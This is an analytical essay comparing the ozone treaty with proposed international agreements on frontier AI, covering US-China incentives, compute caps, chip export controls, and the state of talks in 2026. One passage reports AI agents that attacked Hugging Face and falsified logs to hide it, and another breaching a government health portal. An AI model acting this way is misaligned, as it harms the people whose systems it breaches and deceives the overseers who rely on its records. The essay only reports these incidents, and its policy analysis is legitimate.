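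One reply to the charge of regulatory capture, drawn from the ozone case, is that a company's motives matter less than what the rule requires. DuPont hoped to profit from limits on CFCs, but American production still fell almost to nothing. A binding government limit on dangerous AI would work equally well whether or not Anthropic profited from it.

This reply depends on self-interested companies supporting a limit that binds them. DuPont could do so because it had another product to sell to customers who gave up CFCs. An AI developer's next product is a more capable model, which a cap would forbid. The developer can profit from audits, controls on its rivals and perhaps from a slower race, but it has no comparable substitute to sell under a cap.

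The ozone treaty also became much stricter than DuPont had wanted, because governments could keep tightening it. Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. It would also override many state laws, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to preserve stricter state laws, which would let states keep tightening the rules even if Congress did nothing.

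## What an agreement on AI could take from the ozone treaty

The EPA estimated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. No government became more powerful by making more CFCs than its rivals. An agreement on AI would depend mainly on the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing capacity. It is much less clear that either would gain by stopping alone, and both see AI as a source of power.

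### What the United States and China would gain

The main interest the United States and China share is keeping control of AI. A system that escaped its developers could harm both countries, whichever built it. *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that all countries' interests align on "preventing AI from taking over from people". Criminals and terrorists also threaten both governments. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

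But the United States and China each hope to gain an advantage over the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Each therefore has a reason to keep going. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals to restrict a capability as a trap (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

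Which consideration matters more depends largely on how likely a government thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose each country would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and a country that stops would lose 20 in progress. If only one country races, its lead is worth 30 to it and the other loses 30. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both race, 9% if one does and 2% if neither does. The table also shows what happens if the lead is worth 60, or if all three chances are a tenth as large.

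| What a country gets | Danger 10%, lead worth 30 | Danger 10%, lead worth 60 | Danger 1%, lead worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | −100 | −100 | −10 |
| Both stop | −40 | −40 | −22 |
| It stops alone | −140 | −170 | −59 |
| It races alone | −60 | −30 | +21 |

If the danger is 10% and the lead is worth 30, each country prefers to stop when it is confident that the other will, so an agreement mostly needs good verification. If the lead is worth 60, each does better by racing regardless of what the other does. An agreement then also needs penalties, as the ozone treaty did for countries that might have stayed out. If the danger is 1%, both are better off racing, and no treaty design will change that. Neither country would stop alone in any of these cases.

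Military value does not rule out an agreement between rivals. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defences against nuclear missiles. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Belfield notes that the two sides checked compliance with the arms agreements of the early 1970s using satellites, aerial photography and seismographs, without entering each other's territory. But satellites would reveal much less about what AI chips are computing.

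### A measured hole and a disputed forecast

The governments that met in Montreal could point to measurements of the ozone hole. The closest equivalent for AI is the series of incidents in 2026. VOA reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents make it harder to treat the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation treated it that way when American officials raised it at talks in Switzerland in 2024.

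Still, these incidents are far less serious than the catastrophe that would best justify a strict limit. Predicting such a catastrophe from them requires a forecast of what future systems will be able to do, and informed people disagree about that. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic quoted by Common Dreams, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, was more cautious in an interview that allAfrica carried in July, saying that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. A government could accept Bengio's claim and still think the chance of such harm is very small.

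The 1987 negotiators relied on forecasts, as negotiators of an AI agreement would, and signed before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. But anyone with the right instruments could measure the hole every spring. AI incidents are harder to track because they happen irregularly and the companies involved hold most of the records. A developer can also fix one weakness without anyone learning how many others remain.

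Researchers might be able to design tests that produce more persuasive evidence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the researcher Righetti's suggestion to start from the result that would convince policymakers and work back to a test. One example is a randomised trial of whether an AI model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Current tests are harder to interpret, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be little help in a laboratory. Such a trial could measure one kind of misuse before a disaster. It is hard to think of an equally direct test for whether people will lose control of a system that nobody has built yet.

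### Which treaties the proposals follow

Most writers who have designed an AI agreement borrow more from nuclear arms control than from the ozone treaty. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) are an exception, at least in the sources they cite. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes that a single international body, MAGIC, should be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep training runs below 10²⁴ operations, though narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging could continue.

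Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent because countries agreed to give up CFCs and moved to "safer HFC technology". This rather simplifies the history, since most users of ozone-depleting chemicals switched to something other than HFCs or learned to manage with less. The treaty also never gave one body a monopoly, and chemical companies kept competing to sell replacements. At best, the treaty is a precedent for countries' willingness to act together, which is a matter of political feasibility that the paper explicitly leaves aside.

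*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Miotti (2023) drafted with Akash Wasil, sets out a similar limit in treaty articles. The draft borrows principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention and, like them, would forbid possession as well as production. Its preamble compares the danger of AI to that of nuclear war.

Belfield's reason for using the nuclear model has more to do with supply. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, expensive and useful for both good and harm. Belfield proposes four institutions:

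- national rules for training frontier models
- an international agency that sets standards, inspects data centres and helps members benefit from AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power
- a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members export advanced chips only to countries that meet the agency's standards
- a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies train frontier models together.

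Scholefield and colleagues reviewed a range of proposals and recommended a less drastic treaty. Developers could still train above a computing threshold but would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

Finke asks how a cap on AI training should end. Finke surveys mostly weapons treaties and thinks the closest match is START, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear forces. But Finke's main recommendation adapts the Vienna Convention, the research agreement that preceded the Montreal Protocol.

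| Proposal | Main limit | Main models | Tools in common with the ozone treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Only MAGIC may train above 10²⁴ operations | Ozone treaty, Manhattan Project | Trade limits on outsiders, shared benefits, exemptions |
| Miotti | Ban above 10²⁴ operations | Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties | Self-reporting, regular revision, shared benefits |
| Belfield | Advanced chips only for countries that meet safety standards | IAEA, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Trade limits on outsiders, access for members |
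| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a threshold, with power to pause | Several, including the IAEA | A threshold that members can revise |
| Finke | Cap on computing for training | Arms control, Vienna Convention | Some terms left for a later agreement |

### Counting chips or training runs

An AI agreement could give each country an allowance of chips based on how many it had in a chosen year, as the ozone treaty did with CFCs. Miotti's draft would have governments report where their large clusters are. Belfield thinks a chip register could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

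Setting the allowances would be much harder than collecting the figures. Miailhe estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%. If both froze at that level, or both made the same percentage cut, the United States would still have five times as much capacity as China. China would have little reason to sign, just as India had little reason to accept a CFC limit based on its low consumption.

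The ozone treaty dealt with this by giving developing countries ten more years. Suppose China had a similar delay while the United States froze, and its capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent world rate. It would catch up after *t* years, where

15 × 3.3ᵗ = 75, so *t* ≈ 1.3

China probably could not get chips that fast under present export controls, but even a delay of two or three years could lose the United States its lead. American officials did not have to worry about losing such a lead when China made more refrigerators.

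A limit on the size of each training run avoids this problem, because the same number applies to everybody and needs no base year. This is probably one reason most of the proposals use it. But a government has to see inside data centres to count training runs, whereas it can count chips from sales records.

### Export controls and the missing way in

Chip export controls resemble the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members. Hausenloy and colleagues would use them against countries that refused to join or broke the rules. Belfield argues that the threat would work because chips go out of date too quickly for anyone to stockpile enough to stay at the frontier for long.

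A country could end the ozone treaty's ban on trade with it by joining, which made the ban useful for recruiting members. The existing American chip controls lack this feature. Let *C* be what a country loses by accepting limits on AI, and *T* what it loses by being unable to buy chips, leaving aside for now the benefits of a safer world.

| | Join | Stay out | Better to join if |
|---|---|---|---|
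| Joining ends the ban | −*C* | −*T* | *T* is larger than *C* |
| The ban stays either way | −*C* − *T* | −*T* | never |

Making the ban harsher does nothing to encourage China to join if the ban would stay even after China joined. Belfield's chips agreement would fix this by offering chips to any country if inspectors could verify its safeguards. But Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies and without China.

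American policy in November 2026 did not offer China such a route. On 16 November the Trump administration announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using data centres there, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies headquartered in the United States were exempt. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That is a sensible way to protect a lead, but it would give China access to the chips only after it had fallen behind.

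China can also retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule, and Chinese shipments of rare earths, minerals that key industries need, remain far below their earlier level (Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*). Countries outside the ozone treaty had no comparable leverage over its members.

The ozone treaty restricted trade in products as well as chemicals. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar idea from Robert Trager and others, who propose an organisation that would certify countries that enforce international AI standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. These restrictions would be harder to enforce on published models than on refrigerators, which customs officers could stop at a port, because a model crosses borders as a file. The threat of restrictions would be most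 effective against companies that sell AI as a paid service, since certified countries could forbid their own firms to buy it.

### How strict the first limit should be

Governments first agreed to halve CFCs and left the harder cuts for later. Miotti's draft AI treaty would have started with much harsher limits. According to Belfield, GPT-4, which people were already using in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 20 times the proposed limit. The draft would have banned its possession and use. Developers would also have needed safeguards for models above a lower threshold of 10²¹ operations, which would have covered even GPT-2, a weak model by then.

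The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend is closer to the 1987 approach, because it lets development continue under supervision. That supervision would depend on tests, however, and they quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot give confident assurances that a system is safe. An institute with the power to pause development would often have to decide without clear evidence, and a developer would have billions of dollars riding on the decision.

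Finke raises a more basic objection to a slow start. Ozone loss was gradual, so governments could let four years pass between the Vienna Convention and the first limits. If AI computing kept growing 3.3-fold a year, four years would multiply it by

3.3⁴ ≈ 119

Finke therefore reverses the order. Governments would cap training at once, and a new organisation would spend up to five years working out the conditions under which they could safely raise the cap. Those conditions would have to cover systems out of human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

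This approach allows for governments not yet knowing what would make advanced AI safe. But they would have to accept the most demanding part first, and a country that wants to race again could refuse to agree on the conditions. Finke also warns that developers who expect a cap to expire could spend the time preparing to expand. The ozone treaty has no expiry date, and no country has left it.

The cap would need frequent changes in the meantime as algorithms improved. Miotti's draft has members review the thresholds at least once a year, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to do so every couple of months. An AI agreement would need a procedure at least as quick as the ozone treaty's adjustments. However, the United States and China would probably insist on a veto, so either could block a tighter limit.

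Letting countries leave is another way to reassure them. Finke suggests four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Under the ozone treaty, a departing country must wait a year. Four months' notice would let a member leave quickly, but it would give the others very little time to persuade it to stay.

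### What expert panels could usefully answer

The ozone treaty's technology panel dealt with questions whose answers governments could check, by comparing its estimates with what factories then achieved.

AI already has scientific panels. The UN's panel published a report in July, and the *International AI Safety Report*, with contributors from 33 countries, appeared in January 2025. Such panels can establish common facts, which matters when delegations disagree about whether a danger exists. Governments most want to know whether the next model will be safe, but nobody has a reliable way to find out.

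Finke considers letting an expert council decide when to relax a cap. One problem is that the experts and the governments may weigh dangers such as mass unemployment and rogue systems differently. Governments might also see the council as a threat to their sovereignty.

A panel could instead start with questions more like those about CFCs, such as which work people can do just as well with older or narrower models, what a delay would cost hospitals or software companies, and which monitoring tools already work in data centres. The experts who know this best work for AI companies and their customers, so the panel would have the same conflicts of interest as the one for ozone, though other companies could at least test its answers.

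### Payments, access and exemptions

No fund is likely to compensate the leading countries or companies for giving up frontier AI. Anthropic alone has promised to spend, mostly on computing, about 6,000 times what the Multilateral Fund approved to end China's CFC production.

Help for other countries is more realistic. Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the UN's talks on AI governance in Geneva in July, told UN News that developing countries worry about falling too far behind ever to catch up. Belfield's proposed agency would offer members computing infrastructure and training, which resembles the bargain that persuaded many countries to accept nuclear inspections.

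Sharing frontier AI spreads the technology an agreement is meant to limit, whereas paying a factory to make refrigerators without CFCs did not spread CFCs. Hausenloy and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having MAGIC share results first, such as medical discoveries from narrow systems, which cost almost nothing to pass on. India's experience with HFC technology suggests that the treaty should set the terms of access, because companies may otherwise charge more than new members can pay.

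Exemptions pose a similar problem. A small exemption for methyl bromide did little harm, but a single exempted training run could produce the model that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

Methyl bromide exemptions took more than two years to arrange, and an AI developer that waited that long for permission would fall several generations behind. Exempting categories of system, as MAGIC does for narrow AI, would be quicker to administer, as long as officials can tell a narrow system from a general one.

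Armed forces would probably make the strongest demands for exemptions. Miotti's draft applies its ban to both military and civilian systems. Governments may not accept this. But if each could exempt whatever it considered vital to national security, the ban would bind only companies, and perhaps not those with defence contracts.

### Talks up to December 2026

The United States and China have moved from informal discussion to a few modest commitments.

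| When and where | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2023, Woodside, California | First high-level talks on the dangers of AI |
| 2024, Switzerland | No agreement, as the Chinese side turned the discussion to export controls |
| November 2024, Peru | Biden and Xi agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to begin a government dialogue on AI |
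| September 2026, Washington | They agree to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | They agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent |

Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model helped revive the talks, the Los Angeles Times reports. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) covers the September agreement, which the White House calls the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the agreement gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would disclose.

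Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on what counts as serious. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). This is at most an early version of the Vienna Convention on ozone, since the two countries would share information without agreeing to any limits.

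Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) cites Bessent as the source for the military commitment. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement, but the only specific commitment in the other reports is the military one.

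On the same day as the meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, though he acknowledged that AI carried some risks (Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). China wants the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China risks little by supporting global rules while the United States refuses them, so its support is weak evidence that it would accept a cap.

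Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries proposed compulsory risk assessments before release and an international agency for frontier AI (IPS Journal, *Everyone involved, no one in charge*). In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The countries behind the proposal could build support for a treaty, but they don't control the largest developers.

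Scholefield and colleagues identify the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention as the first binding treaty on AI. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no cap on chips or training.

Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. McGuire thought the limited results of their September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.
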